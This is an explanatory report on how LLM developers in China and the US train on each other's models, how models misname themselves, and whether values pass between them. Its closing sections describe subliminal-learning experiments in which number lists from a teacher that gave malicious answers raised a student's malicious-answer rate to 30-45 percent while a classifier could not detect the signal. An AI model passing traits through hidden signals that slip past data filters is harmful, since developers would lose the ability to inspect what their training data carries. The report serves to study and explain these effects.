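| Exchanges with Claude | Tokens | Share of 14.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 150,000 | 150 million | 0.001% |
| Moonshot, 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 0.02% |
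| MiniMax, 13 million | 13 billion | 0.09% |

DeepSeek could easily have taken in more text from American models by accident than through deliberate queries. If OpenAI's models had written one in every 100,000 tokens of DeepSeek's web text, that would match the 150 million tokens from Claude. One in a thousand would be 14.8 billion tokens, about a hundred times as much. DeepSeek has not published the real proportion. The subjects probably differ too, because people post chatbots' answers about relationships, religion and politics as well as their code, whereas the deliberate queries were mostly technical.

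The same 150,000 exchanges could make up a much larger share of the data used in post-training. The Shanghai researchers used 10,750 examples for their Qwen model, and DeepSeek started R1's reasoning training with thousands. The 150,000 answers from Claude would make up 15 percent of a post-training set of one million examples and half of a set of 300,000.

The training stage matters because pretraining leaves the model with many voices and no consistent opinion. Its pretraining text includes what divorce lawyers, priests, novelists and angry teenagers have written about marriage, and it can continue in any of their voices, though some come more easily than others. A few thousand consistent post-training examples can be enough to determine which voice the assistant uses, because they don't need to teach the model anything new about marriage. They also come late, so less training follows to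 dilute them.

This fits the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, in which example answers had the most influence. It also fits those by Waight and colleagues, who changed Llama's answers about China with only 6,400 articles at the end of pretraining. Leanings from earlier in pretraining can still persist, but distillation shouldn't be dismissed just because it supplied only a thousandth of a percent of the text.

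Claude's answers may also have more or less than 15 percent of the influence on values, even though they make up 15 percent of the examples. Suppose 10,000 of the million examples ask for personal advice. Claude wrote none of the advice if all 150,000 of its answers are about code, but half of it if 5,000 of them are advice. An outsider who knows only that Claude wrote 150,000 answers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

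Billions of distilled tokens are only around a tenth of a percent of a large pretraining corpus. If distillation is the core of Chinese companies' strategy, as the agencies claim, it must be through post-training, where good answers are expensive to produce and a small number of them can have a large effect.

### NVIDIA's models learn from Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM

In a July 2026 statement, China's commerce ministry accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models. The statement came days after a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3, according to the Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). In September, the ministry's spokesperson added that some American firms had disclosed the practice themselves. Neither statement names a company in the reported versions, but NVIDIA's documentation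 supports the claim in at least one case.

NVIDIA publishes unusually detailed lists of the training data for its Nemotron family of open models. The list for the largest, Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA (2026) released in June, includes dozens of synthetic pretraining datasets. Alibaba's Qwen3 helped to produce two of the three largest for which NVIDIA gives a size. One holds 415.8 billion tokens that Qwen3 and a model from the French company Mistral produced from Common Crawl pages. The other holds 389.9 billion tokens of web text that Qwen3 translated. Together they equal about 4 percent of the roughly 20 trillion tokens in Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining, if the model trained on each dataset once. They also contain nearly 50 times as much text as all the exchanges that Anthropic counted for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, assuming 1,000 tokens per exchange.

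The comparison exaggerates Qwen's influence, because most of this text began as someone else's web page. When Qwen translates an American advice column, the advice stays American unless the translation softens it. The same applies to the English Wikipedia articles that a Qwen3 model revised for clarity and formatting (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). Other datasets contain more of the Chinese models' own content. For *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers started with 88,600 science questions and had DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models write new ones in three rounds. These new questions, however, are about physics and chemistry.

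The post-training data is more relevant to values. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a smaller model from August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) lists a set of 644,286 items, presumably conversations, in which Z.AI's GLM-5 answered prompts that people had typed into a public site for comparing chatbots. GLM-5 wrote four replies to each prompt, and a scoring model picked the best. The scoring model's name indicates that NVIDIA built it on Qwen3. In this part of its training, the American model learned how to talk to ordinary users from replies that one Chinese model wrote and a descendant of another selected.

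NVIDIA also used Chinese models to generate a small amount of explicitly moral material. A Qwen3 model and Mistral's Mixtral produced 15.2 million tokens based on Moral Stories and Social Chemistry, two collections about right and wrong in everyday life. Mixtral alone produced another 327 million. American teacher models also appear throughout the lists, especially OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, so Nemotron is not a copy of a Chinese model.

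Of the six companies in the US agencies' advisory, all except StepFun made models that NVIDIA used as teachers. If the agencies are right, some of what NVIDIA's models learned from Kimi, MiniMax and GLM may originally have come from Claude or GPT. NVIDIA also shares its data, so developers who use it may be training on text from Chinese models. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another open model, lists among the model's training material an NVIDIA dataset partly generated by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. It adds that anyone who distributes a model trained on that dataset must follow the terms of the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

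Alibaba and DeepSeek release their models for others to download and use on stated terms, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. This difference in licensing matters for the argument about theft, but a model trained on another model's answers learns the same thing from them whether or not its developer had permission to use them.

When NVIDIA audited its synthetic data, it found that some teacher models, which it does not name, occasionally produced reasoning and final answers that favoured particular political entities or promoted "nationalistic narratives". It deleted every example that matched a set of telltale keywords and patterns. Such a filter can catch an answer that praises a party or a leader, but not one that nudges a reader towards staying married for the children's sake, because that answer contains no telltale wording. American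 developers may thus be doing what Chinese developers seem to do, correcting the inherited politics they notice and leaving other inherited values alone.

### Chinese models inside American products

American companies also build directly on Chinese models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the House of Representatives published a report on this practice. Its main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the chairs found that companies use the Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at the work.

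Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and the Chinese models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls daily. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company pays the developers, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use Chinese models.

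A developer that builds on a finished model inherits much more from it than one that only trains on its answers. Airbnb's customised Qwen starts with everything that Alibaba's pretraining and post-training gave it. If Qwen is tolerant about divorce, Airbnb's version will probably be tolerant too, since a travel company has no reason to train it on the subject. Such a model is also hard to classify, because a survey could call it American based on the product's developer or Chinese based on the model's origin.

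According to the foreword to the report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee, a company that adopts a model also takes in the "priorities, assumptions, and choices" of the people who developed it. The committees also say that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If both claims are right, some of the assumptions that American companies import with Qwen may have come from American models. The committees also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. If that data includes example answers that Americans wrote or graded, American judgements could also reach Chinese models without passing through an American model.

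### Which way did the values go?

Similarities between two models are much harder to interpret when Chinese and American developers train on each other's models. If Nemotron and Qwen give nearly identical answers about family life, Qwen may have learned them from GPT-4, Nemotron may have learned them from Qwen, or both may have learned them from gpt-oss or from the same web pages. Comparing the finished models can't show which of these happened, and knowing the developers' nationalities doesn't help much.

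American developers' training on Chinese models casts less doubt on the older survey results than Chinese developers' training on American models does. The American models that Haslett and colleagues surveyed came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and date from 2025 or earlier, while the documented American use of text from Chinese models is NVIDIA's and mostly more recent. Learning from DeepSeek is therefore unlikely to explain why Claude and GPT-4 resembled it. As more American developers train on Chinese models' outputs, though, that explanation will become harder to rule out in surveys of newer models.

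Even if Chinese and American developers train on each other's outputs, that can't explain why their models resemble Americans in particular. Such training alone would make the models more alike, but their views could as easily end up near Chinese opinion as near American opinion.

NVIDIA's openness lets researchers test part of this. They could post-train one copy of a Nemotron base model on the GLM-5 conversations and another on gpt-oss's answers to the same prompts, then give both copies the World Values Survey. If the GLM-5 copy's answers were closer to those of Chinese respondents, Chinese models would be passing on some Chinese values. If the two copies answered alike, it would suggest that training on a Chinese model's outputs has the same effect on these questions as training on an American model's.

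## What does it show when a Chinese model says it is ChatGPT?

A Chinese model that says it is ChatGPT has probably trained on some of ChatGPT's answers. Those answers are common on the web, so the false name is only weak evidence that the developer deliberately queried OpenAI's models. It is even weaker evidence about the model's values. American and European models also misidentify themselves, sometimes as Chinese models, and a model built largely on GPT's outputs can name its own developer correctly.

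### From DeepSeek V3 to the current models

The best-known case dates from December 2024, when users of DeepSeek's new V3 model noticed that it sometimes said it was ChatGPT. The AI researcher Lucas Beyer tried it eight times, and it said it was ChatGPT five times and DeepSeek three times, according to the technology site Neowin. Beyer thought this gave a rough idea of what was in the training data. The TechRadar column *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT* treated a similar answer as proof enough and said DeepSeek's model was possibly "just another offshoot" of OpenAI.

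*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier case involving Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek. Spark appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer, and when a user asked for details of its programming interface, it gave a link to OpenAI's. iFlytek denied that Spark was a relabelled ChatGPT and blamed public datasets that contain such links.

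Many current Chinese models identify themselves correctly, but not all do. ZenMux, a company that resells access to models, asked 48 models in ten languages who they were. Of the 50,700 answers in ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, 84.5 percent were correct and 8.2 percent named another company or its model. Most of the rest were refusals or gave no identity.

| Model | Developer | Correct answers | Most common wrong answer |
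|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-max | Alibaba | 100% | none |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 100% | none |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 97% | OpenAI, 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 88% | Anthropic, 7% |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.AI | 64% | Google, 25% |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 32% | Anthropic, 29% |
| LongCat-2.5-preview | Meituan | 10% | Anthropic, 41% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 8% | OpenAI, 77% |

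DeepSeek's V4 Flash almost always gave the right name, but its successor almost never did. The simpler possible explanation is that DeepSeek taught V4 Flash its name and neglected to teach the successor, though it might also have started using far more of OpenAI's text between the two models.

### Why a model gets its own name wrong

A model has no record of where it came from, so when someone asks who it is, it produces a likely continuation, as it does for any other question. On web pages written since late 2022, an assistant's reply that begins "I am" has often continued with "ChatGPT". According to *some models don't identify with their official name*, a LessWrong forum post, nearly all early assistants called themselves ChatGPT because their training text contained no other example of an AI assistant.

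The web has since come to include many answers from other chatbots, and the name a model is most likely to give now depends on the context. A follow-up post, *who do llms self identify as*, suggests that an assistant writing in Chinese is more likely to be DeepSeek, so a model asked in Chinese may say it is DeepSeek.

Developers can get a model to identify itself correctly by including many versions of "Who made you?" in post-training, each with the correct reply. They can also tell the model its name in a system prompt, a hidden instruction placed before the conversation. iFlytek evidently did something like this, because by the time Li and colleagues tested Spark, it was answering every question about its identity with the same stock introduction.

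Post-training has a large effect on how often models claim to be other models. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used prompts meant to confuse base and post-trained versions of the same models about their origins. The smallest Qwen 2.5 they tested falsely claimed to be another known model in about 21 percent of attempts as a base model and 0.1 percent after post-training. For the larger of two Llama 3.1 models, the rate fell from 29 to 8 percent. Llama, an American model, had the highest rate among the base models. The base models' false names most likely came from the web, since these models had not yet been through post-training.

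A model that has learned its name in one language does not always give it correctly in another. Tencent's Hy3-preview gave the right name 98 percent of the time in simplified Chinese and 1 percent of the time in French. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so 47 percent of the time in simplified Chinese and never in Japanese. Their developers probably taught them their names mostly in Chinese, so in other languages the models relied on what they had learned from the web.

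Models that reason before answering may be better at identifying themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four such models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, while non-reasoning models showed no clear recognition of their own identity. But reasoning helps only if the model has learned the right name. For example, *some models don't identify with their official name* quotes a note in DeepSeek V3's reasoning to respond "As ChatGPT".

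### How common the problem is

Li and colleagues put 77 questions to 27 models, most of them Chinese, and found that seven (26 percent) misidentified themselves or their developers. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey in which 11 of 41 models (27 percent) named the wrong developer. Six of the 11 never gave the right one, and three corrected themselves when challenged.

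These percentages depend heavily on how often the researchers ask, because a model that gives a wrong name once in a thousand answers still counts as confused in a large enough survey. *who do llms self identify as* covered 190 models in eight languages, with several versions of the question and five answers to each. About 60 percent of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but only about 8 percent of all answers were wrong, and the median model was wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

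Li and colleagues also tested whether the confused models were copies. They gave models the same questions and compared how often each used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Two versions of OpenAI's old GPT-2 had nearly the same profile, while the confused models differed a lot from the models they claimed to be. Li and colleagues concluded that the false names were hallucinations, not signs of reuse.

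That is good evidence against the suspicion that a company has put its own label on someone else's model. It is little evidence about whether the company trained its model on another model's answers, because a developer could fine-tune a model on 10,000 of ChatGPT's replies without giving it ChatGPT's exact ratio of nouns to verbs. "Hallucination" is not an alternative to training data as an explanation, because a model that wrongly calls itself ChatGPT must have learned that name from some text.

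### Wrong names from the West, right names from a distilled model

A model that gives a false name was not necessarily distilled from the model it names. Asked in Chinese, Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Wenxin, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu. Li and colleagues recount that its predecessor, Bard, said in Chinese that Baidu, not Google, had developed it, and kept saying so after the user switched to English. Google is unlikely to have built its chatbots on Baidu's, so they probably picked up the name from Chinese web pages.

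There are also many cases of American and European models misidentifying themselves. *who do llms self identify as* recorded an OpenAI model saying in Chinese that Anthropic had developed it, and Claude models claiming to be Qwen in Chinese and DeepSeek-V3 in Russian. Gemini and Mistral models called themselves GPT in Japanese. In Zheng and colleagues' survey, four models claimed to come from DeepSeek, but only one was Chinese. Two came from the American companies Arcee and Prime Intellect, and one from the German company TNG. TNG had built its model from DeepSeek's, so that claim was close to true.

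A model that seems to give a false name can be correct if the company hosting it has substituted one model for another. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) tested companies that host other developers' models. One offered Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but when asked its name, the model said it was Gemma 4, from Google DeepMind. Its answers to other questions also matched Gemma's, and the host's bills were based on Gemma's way of counting words. Parikh concluded that customers who asked for Llama were getting Gemma, though the host denied it. Surveys that reach models through such companies may occasionally record a swap like this as confusion.

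A model trained on text from GPT models also doesn't necessarily say it is GPT. Microsoft openly used such text to train Phi-4, but when Lee and colleagues questioned the model, it mostly said that Microsoft had developed it, or Microsoft together with OpenAI. In Zheng and colleagues' survey, only one way of asking led it to claim to be an OpenAI model. Lee and colleagues suspect that Microsoft deliberately curated the training data about Phi-4's identity.

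Moonshot's Kimi models may be a Chinese example. In early 2026, Kimi K2.5 called itself another model in 39 percent of answers, according to *some models don't identify with their official name*, and it could introduce itself as Claude in response to just "hi". The newer K2.6 and K3.1 Pro identified themselves correctly in at least 99.7 percent of ZenMux's trials. Accusations against Moonshot grew over the same period, and the US agencies now allege that it used Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. If they are right, Moonshot kept distilling Claude while getting better at teaching its models their own names. The two models in the table that most often claimed to be Anthropic's come from Meituan and Tencent, which are not among the six companies in the agencies' advisory.

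Still, a wrong name can hint at which models' outputs a model was trained on. When NVIDIA's Nemotron models misname themselves, they tend to say Qwen or ChatGPT, and NVIDIA's documentation lists models from Alibaba and OpenAI among their teachers. Between 95 and 100 percent of the wrong names from Kimi K2, its September 2025 update and K2.5 were Claude, so these models had apparently learned that particular name. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88 percent of answers, but it spread these over more than a dozen identities and seems never to have learned a name. Web pages are a poorer explanation for "Claude" than for "ChatGPT", because far fewer of them contain Claude's answers.

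### How far a false name should change our minds

A model's false claim to be ChatGPT is evidence of distillation to the extent that distilled models make this claim more often than other models do.

Imagine 100 Chinese developers, of whom 30 deliberately trained a model on answers from OpenAI's models and 70 did not. Of the 30 models trained that way, 40 percent sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, which makes 12. Of the other 70, which only picked up ChatGPT's answers from the web, 20 percent do so, which makes 14. If a model calls itself ChatGPT, it is one of these 26, and the chance that its developer distilled on purpose is 12 in 26, or 46 percent. Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation:

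$$P(\text{distilled} \mid \text{"ChatGPT"}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.3}{0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.12}{0.26} \approx 0.46$$

The false name raises the probability of deliberate distillation from 30 to 46 percent, still slightly below even odds. The table keeps the starting probability at 30 percent and varies the other inputs.

| What the model says | Distilled models that say it | Other models that say it | Chance of deliberate distillation |
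|---|---|---|---|
| It is ChatGPT | 40% | 20% | 46% |
| It is ChatGPT, but the web contains hardly any chatbot answers | 40% | 2% | 90% |
| It is a model whose answers are rarer on the web, such as Claude | 40% | 5% | 77% |
| Its own name | 60% | 80% | 24% |

(In the third row, the 30 developers distilled Claude instead.) People who take a false name as proof of distillation are roughly assuming the situation in the second row. That situation stopped being realistic once people began posting ChatGPT's answers widely online, and DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its training data contained many of them. The last row shows that a correct name is little evidence against distillation. If every developer taught its models their names thoroughly, a correct name would leave the estimate at 30 percent.

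Beyer's five answers out of eight show that V3 called itself ChatGPT often and not by a fluke. But they all come from one model with one training history, so they do not count as five separate pieces of evidence. Asking V3 another thousand times would measure the rate more precisely but would not show where the behavior came from.

A model can be distilled from another without its values changing. Suppose that deliberate distillation changes a model's answers about divorce in one case out of four, because so many of the queries are about code. Before the model says it is ChatGPT, the chance that distillation changed its answers about divorce is a quarter of 30 percent, or 7.5 percent. Afterwards, it is a quarter of 46 percent, or 11.5 percent. The false name therefore raises the estimate by only four percentage points.

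That calculation ignores some evidence that a distilled model's name gives about which of the teacher's answers it trained on. A model is more likely to pick up the words "I'm Claude" from conversations than from solutions to equations, and conversations are also more likely to include advice about marriage. A consistent false name should therefore raise the estimate a little more than it does in the example. A correct name is no reason to think that the model didn't pick up the teacher's values, since the word "ChatGPT" is much easier to filter out of training data than a relaxed view of divorce.

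### Looking for better evidence in the wording

Lee and colleagues measured distillation in two ways, by false names and by similarity of answers. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest scores for false names, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. But some of the prompts mentioned other models or companies, which may have led the models to give those names. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.25 when the researchers counted every false claim to be another known model, and 0.07 when they counted only names that the prompt had not suggested.

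For the second measure, they gave several models the same prompts and had another model grade how closely each answer resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar).

| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| An earlier version of GPT-4o | 4.24 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 4.05 |
| Phi-4 | 4.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 |
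| Doubao-Pro | 3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 |

The two measures agree fairly well. The three Chinese models that gave the most false names also wrote most like GPT-4o, and Doubao, also Chinese, scored low on both. The measures disagree on Phi-4, which is known to have been trained partly on GPT output. The similarity score is the better guide there, since it rates Phi-4 as close to GPT-4o as GLM-4-Plus is.

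Similar answers don't reliably show that one model learned from another, either. DeepSeek made a set of small models by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. On mathematics problems, their similarity to R1 ranged from only 3.24 to 3.78. R1's own similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview was 4.68, though DeepSeek denies that R1 learned from OpenAI's reasoning examples. Judged by these scores alone, R1 would seem to have learned more from o1-preview than the small models learned from R1. Two capable models that solve a problem correctly and explain it clearly will often write similar answers.

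Stock phrases are more specific evidence. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of 200 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and numbered headings such as "Step 1" in all 200 answers from Llama 3.3. A student that keeps using one of these patterns reveals which teacher it learned from. But a developer can remove the pattern by asking the teacher to write in a different format, so this evidence is easiest to find when the developer hasn't tried to hide it.

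Small, useless habits are harder to remove because nobody thinks of them. Parikh asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell" or "Name a poet". Most models agree on most of these, but a model that says "petrichor" where the others say "lavender" tends to say it again. Forty answers identified the right model 92.5 percent of the time. Unexpectedly, Palmyra X5, which the American company Writer markets as its own model, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. Parikh points out that this shows only that the two answer alike, not that one comes from the other.

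Such a fingerprint can show which model a developer started from without showing which model supplied the training answers. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared the words that models were likely to produce first in response to test prompts, including the same small DeepSeek models trained on R1's answers (the "students"). Each student's closest match was either a relative of the Qwen or Llama model that DeepSeek had started from, or another student built on the same family. The students were not reliably closer to DeepSeek-V3, the model behind R1, than other Chinese companies' models were (p = 0.13, with only 13 models). *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that distilled models keep recognisable fingerprints of their own, though rewording the text makes these fainter.

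### Shared mistakes

Shared mistakes can be a sign of copying because there are many ways to be wrong, but they are weaker evidence for language models than for students. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. Models from the same company or with the same architecture do this more, as one would expect if they share ancestry. But so do more accurate models, even when they come from different companies.

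Forecasting gives a similar result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from three rival companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 questions about future events. The models' errors were highly correlated, with coefficients between 0.74 and 0.82. The study suggests overlapping web text, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible reasons. If errors this similar can arise without distillation, a Chinese model that makes many of the same errors as GPT-4o did not necessarily learn them from GPT-4o.

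As in the Bayesian example, a shared mistake is good evidence of copying only if students who did not copy rarely make it. If two students both write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, they may just share a common misconception. But if both give the same wrong date for an obscure treaty, one of them probably copied, because students who did not copy would very rarely make that mistake.

The most telling case in Lee and colleagues' study is Qwen-Max. When they pressed it about its identity, about a third of its false claims involved Claude. It often declined to play a role and then said it was Claude, in words strikingly similar to those Claude used under the same pressure. This is better evidence than V3's calling itself ChatGPT, because Claude is a rarer name and the phrases also match. It suggests that Qwen-Max's training data included some of Claude's refusals, though a refusal to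 play a role doesn't express any view about marriage.

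## Does training on another model's answers pass on its values?

Training on another model's answers passes on its values when the answers express them. Values can also pass through answers that never mention them, but this effect has usually been weak between models from different families. The main exception is an experiment in which training on ordinary science answers changed how readily the student models accepted a risk of harm to people.

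In open transfer, the training text states or implies the value. For example, the text might include a reply telling a wife that unhappiness is reason enough to leave, and the student learns to write such replies. In hidden transfer, training on text about something else, such as algebra, still changes the student's answers about marriage. A developer can look for open transfer by reading the data, but there are no obvious signs of hidden transfer to find. Hidden transfer matters here because most of the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to Chinese companies were technical.

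### Open transfer through example answers

Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's positions. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and tested them every 100 or 500 steps. They trained some copies on WildChat's conversations with GPT-3.5 and others on Alpaca, a set of artificial tasks with answers by another early OpenAI model.

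The models quickly shifted toward the most common position in their training data. On immigration, about 72 percent of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral, and training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. That share was near its peak after 9 percent of the training steps. In Alpaca, 67 percent of the relevant answers were supportive, and training on it raised the same model's share of supportive answers by 15 points, while its neutral share barely changed. Qwen followed the same pattern.

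This is direct evidence that an American model's answers can set a Chinese base model's positions. But training on WildChat mostly made Qwen avoid taking sides, as GPT-3.5 does, while training on Alpaca made it more likely to agree. Both sets of answers came from OpenAI's models, so knowing that a model was trained on American outputs isn't enough to predict its positions. Bhatia and colleagues didn't compare the models with survey respondents, so we can't say whether either dataset made Qwen more like Americans. They also studied only post-training, so pretraining may matter more than their results suggest.

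Preference optimisation usually changed less, but one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca had moved the smallest Llama on immigration. When Bhatia and colleagues wrote new pairs whose two answers took opposite sides, the popular method DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points, while another, PPO, left it unchanged. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. Such grades could have changed a model's views on divorce if the answers took different sides and Claude consistently graded one side higher. If the answers differed only in style, the model would have learned which style Claude graded higher.

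### Majorities in the training data grow

A student model can exaggerate the majority opinion in its training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained models on survey answers, controlling what share matched each of two groups' majority views. When 60 percent of the examples matched the Democrats' view, a Llama model sided with Democrats in 72 percent of its answers that matched either party. When 40 percent did, the figure was 26 percent. In a comparison of two education groups, an 80 percent majority in the training data became 97 percent in a model's answers.

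Adding five general-knowledge questions for every opinion question didn't remove this effect. A small set of American advice could therefore shape a model's views even in a training set that is mostly code, if it supplies most of the examples on that subject. The effect also works against minority views. If Claude wrote 30 percent of the examples about divorce and Chinese annotators with the opposite view wrote the rest, the model would probably side with Claude less than 30 percent of the time. Letting the models reason before answering kept their opinions closer to the proportions in the data.

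Later training can undo an inherited view. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced examples removed the lean in every model that Liu, Xu and colleagues tried, but training on balanced preference pairs left most of it. A developer that never writes its own examples about divorce may therefore keep whatever view was in the data it collected.

### Subliminal learning: from owls to numbers and back

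Alex Cloud and colleagues described the best-known kind of hidden transfer in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, which *Nature* published in April 2026. They called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment in these steps:

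1. They instructed a model to love a particular animal, such as an owl, and to think about it all the time. This model was the teacher.
2. They showed the teacher short lists of numbers and asked it to continue them, which gave 30,000 replies.
3. They discarded any reply that was not a properly formatted list of numbers and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction, on those lists. This copy was the student.
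5. They asked the student for its favourite animal and compared its answers with those of a control student, which had learned from the lists of a teacher with no favourite.

The lists contain no words, yet the student often comes to share the teacher's preference. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this with a preference for owls. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters named the owl in 1.1 percent of answers before training and 30.7 percent afterwards. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the rate rose from 1.0 to 17.8 percent. The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points for Qwen and 23 for Llama.

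More serious traits can pass in the same way. When a Qwen student trained on number lists from a Qwen teacher that gave malicious answers, the student's rate of malicious answers rose from 0 to about 30 percent. The Llama student's rate stayed below 1 percent.

### Why shared starting weights pull a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for the effect. In a simplified version, the teacher and the student begin as the same model, with the same weights (another name for parameters). Training the teacher to love owls changes its weights slightly, and $d$ lists those changes. For any prompt about numbers, let $g$ list how much the model's score for a certain next number rises per unit increase in each weight. The teacher's score then differs from the student's by about $g \cdot d$, which is the sum of each weight's change multiplied by its effect on the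 score.

Training the student to imitate the teacher shrinks that difference. Each step moves the student's weights along $g$, in proportion to the difference, with $\eta$ as a small step size:

$$\Delta = \eta\,(g \cdot d)\,g$$

Multiplying the step by $d$ shows how far it goes in the direction that the teacher moved:

$$d \cdot \Delta = \eta\,(g \cdot d)^2 \ge 0$$

A square is never negative, so a small enough step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about.

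Suppose a model has only two weights, and training the teacher to prefer owls raised its first weight by 3 and its second by 1, so $d = (3, 1)$. On one number prompt, the first weight raises the score and the second lowers it, so $g = (1, -1)$ and the teacher's score is 3 − 1 = 2 higher than the student's. With a step size of 0.1, the student's weights move by (0.2, −0.2), which leaves a difference of (2.8, 1.2) from the teacher's. On another number prompt, both weights raise the score, so $g = (1, 1)$, the teacher's score is 2.8 + 1.2 = 4 higher, and the student's weights move by (0.4, 0.4). In total they have moved by (0.6, 0.2), a fifth of the way to the teacher's. If a high first weight makes this model name owls, the student will now name them more often, even though neither prompt mentioned owls.

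This generally fails when the student and teacher start from different weights. The first weight in Qwen has no particular connection with the first weight in Llama. A Qwen student trained on Llama's number lists still changes its weights to fit them, but whether those changes also make it fonder of owls is largely luck. Over thousands of lists, the accidental pushes towards and away from owls would mostly cancel out. In Cloud and colleagues' tests, the preference mostly failed to pass between such models. A Chinese student and an American teacher have different starting weights, unless the Chinese company started from an American model's weights.

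The argument shows that shared weights are enough to pull the student toward the teacher, but not that they are necessary. It also applies only to very small training steps and a teacher whose weights have changed. In many of the experiments, the teacher was only instructed to love owls, and its weights are the same as the student's.

### How weak preferences in the lists add up

Liu, Dong and colleagues explain the case where the teacher follows an instruction. They score each list $r$ by how much likelier the model finds it with the owl instruction than without it:

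$$G(r) = \log P(r \mid \text{owl instruction}) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral instruction})$$

Liu, Dong and colleagues average the last term over several neutral instructions. If the owl instruction raises a list's probability from 0.0010 to 0.0012, the gap is log 1.2, or about 0.18. Other lists have negative gaps, but a teacher with the owl instruction writes lists with positive gaps more often than a neutral model would, so the average gap in its data is positive. A student that learns these lists without the instruction becomes slightly more like a model that has it. They call this "trait-direction drift".

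A single list has little effect. The correlation between a list's gap and the change it caused in one training step was only 0.05 to 0.27. But when ten students were trained on groups of lists sorted by gap, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's drift was 0.77 to 0.85 after 200 steps. This helps explain why filters miss the signal. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

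Liu, Dong and colleagues also tested every combination of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model with 7 to 12 billion parameters. To make the signal more likely to transfer, they trained each student on the 10,000 lists, out of 40,000, that the student itself had rated most owl-like. The table shows how often the student then named the owl.

| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
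| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

In the Qwen column, two American models, Llama and Gemma, taught a Chinese student. Training on Llama's lists had no visible effect on how often Qwen named the owl, which was 1.1 percent of answers before training, and Gemma's lists had very little effect. The tendency to give malicious answers didn't pass between model families either. A Qwen teacher raised a Qwen student's rate of malicious answers to 45 percent, but no teacher from a different family raised any student's rate above 1 percent.

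Qwen students trained on answers from Llama or Gemma at first shifted slightly towards preferring owls, but the shift then partly reversed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that transfer was weak because the internal change behind a preference for owls is partly specific to each model. That part seems to account for most of the change's effect on unrelated text, and it doesn't carry over to a student from another model family.

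### What the later studies of 2026 changed

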